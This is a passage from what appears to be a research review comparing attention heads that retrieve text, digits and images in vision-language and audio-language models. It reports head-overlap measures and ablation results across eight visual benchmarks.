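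Studies of how models read text in images disagree about how many heads carry over from ordinary text retrieval, partly because they use different measures. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) reports Jaccard overlaps between the two sets of heads of 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL-8B, and calls the two kinds of head clearly distinct. If the sets are equal in size, 0.347 means they share about half their heads, which is far more than chance. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that 13 to 15 of the top 20 heads in Qwen3-VL were the same for both tasks, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 across all heads. Fifteen shared heads out of 20 would be a Jaccard overlap of 0.60. The models do seem to differ, but less than the papers' opposite conclusions suggest.

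Ablation gives more direct evidence that these lists matter beyond the test that produced them. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that ablating multimodal retrieval heads severely damages both retrieval and later reasoning, while ablating random heads does minimal damage. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, masking 20 heads that link a description to part of an image lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while masking random heads again had little effect. The linking heads also mattered for questions about attributes, positions and counting.

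Wang and colleagues ran the most careful version of this test. They took the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both spoken and displayed numbers (14 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 10 in SALMONN Pro 4B) and removed them during eight visual benchmarks. In addition to their usual random control, they removed the same number of heads chosen for finding natural images. The table shows the drop in points beyond that of the matched random control.

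| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen: number heads | Qwen: image heads | SALMONN: number heads | SALMONN: image heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | Long documents | 5.8 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| CV-Bench | Spatial perception | 16.3 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| MMStar | General visual reasoning | 12.2 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| CountBenchQA | Counting objects | 9.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | −5.2 |
| MMMU | College-level subjects | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
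| MMMU-Pro | Harder version of MMMU | 8.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| MathVista | Visual mathematics | 22.3 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| MathVision | Harder visual mathematics | 8.2 | 3.0 | 18.8 | 2.3 |

On every benchmark, removing the number heads did more damage than removing random heads. In each model, four of the eight effects remained significant after a Holm correction for multiple comparisons. Wang and colleagues subtracted the damage from removing random heads separately for each benchmark, so general fragility can't easily explain these results. A synthetic test with six-digit numbers thus identified heads that also matter for quite different natural tasks.

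Ablating the number heads also hurt performance more than ablating the image heads in 15 of 16 comparisons, even though the benchmarks are visual. Digits aren't necessarily a better basis for ranking than pictures, because the number heads had to score highly on two tests and the image heads on only one. Requiring a second test removes some heads that rank high by chance.

How much each benchmark depends on the number heads is only weakly related between the two models, with an $R^2$ of 0.09 for the additional drops across the eight tasks. If fragile tasks caused much of the agreement between models in the filings experiment, subtracting random damage should weaken that agreement similarly. Eight benchmarks and two models are too few to establish this, but doing the same subtraction on the company filings would test it directly.
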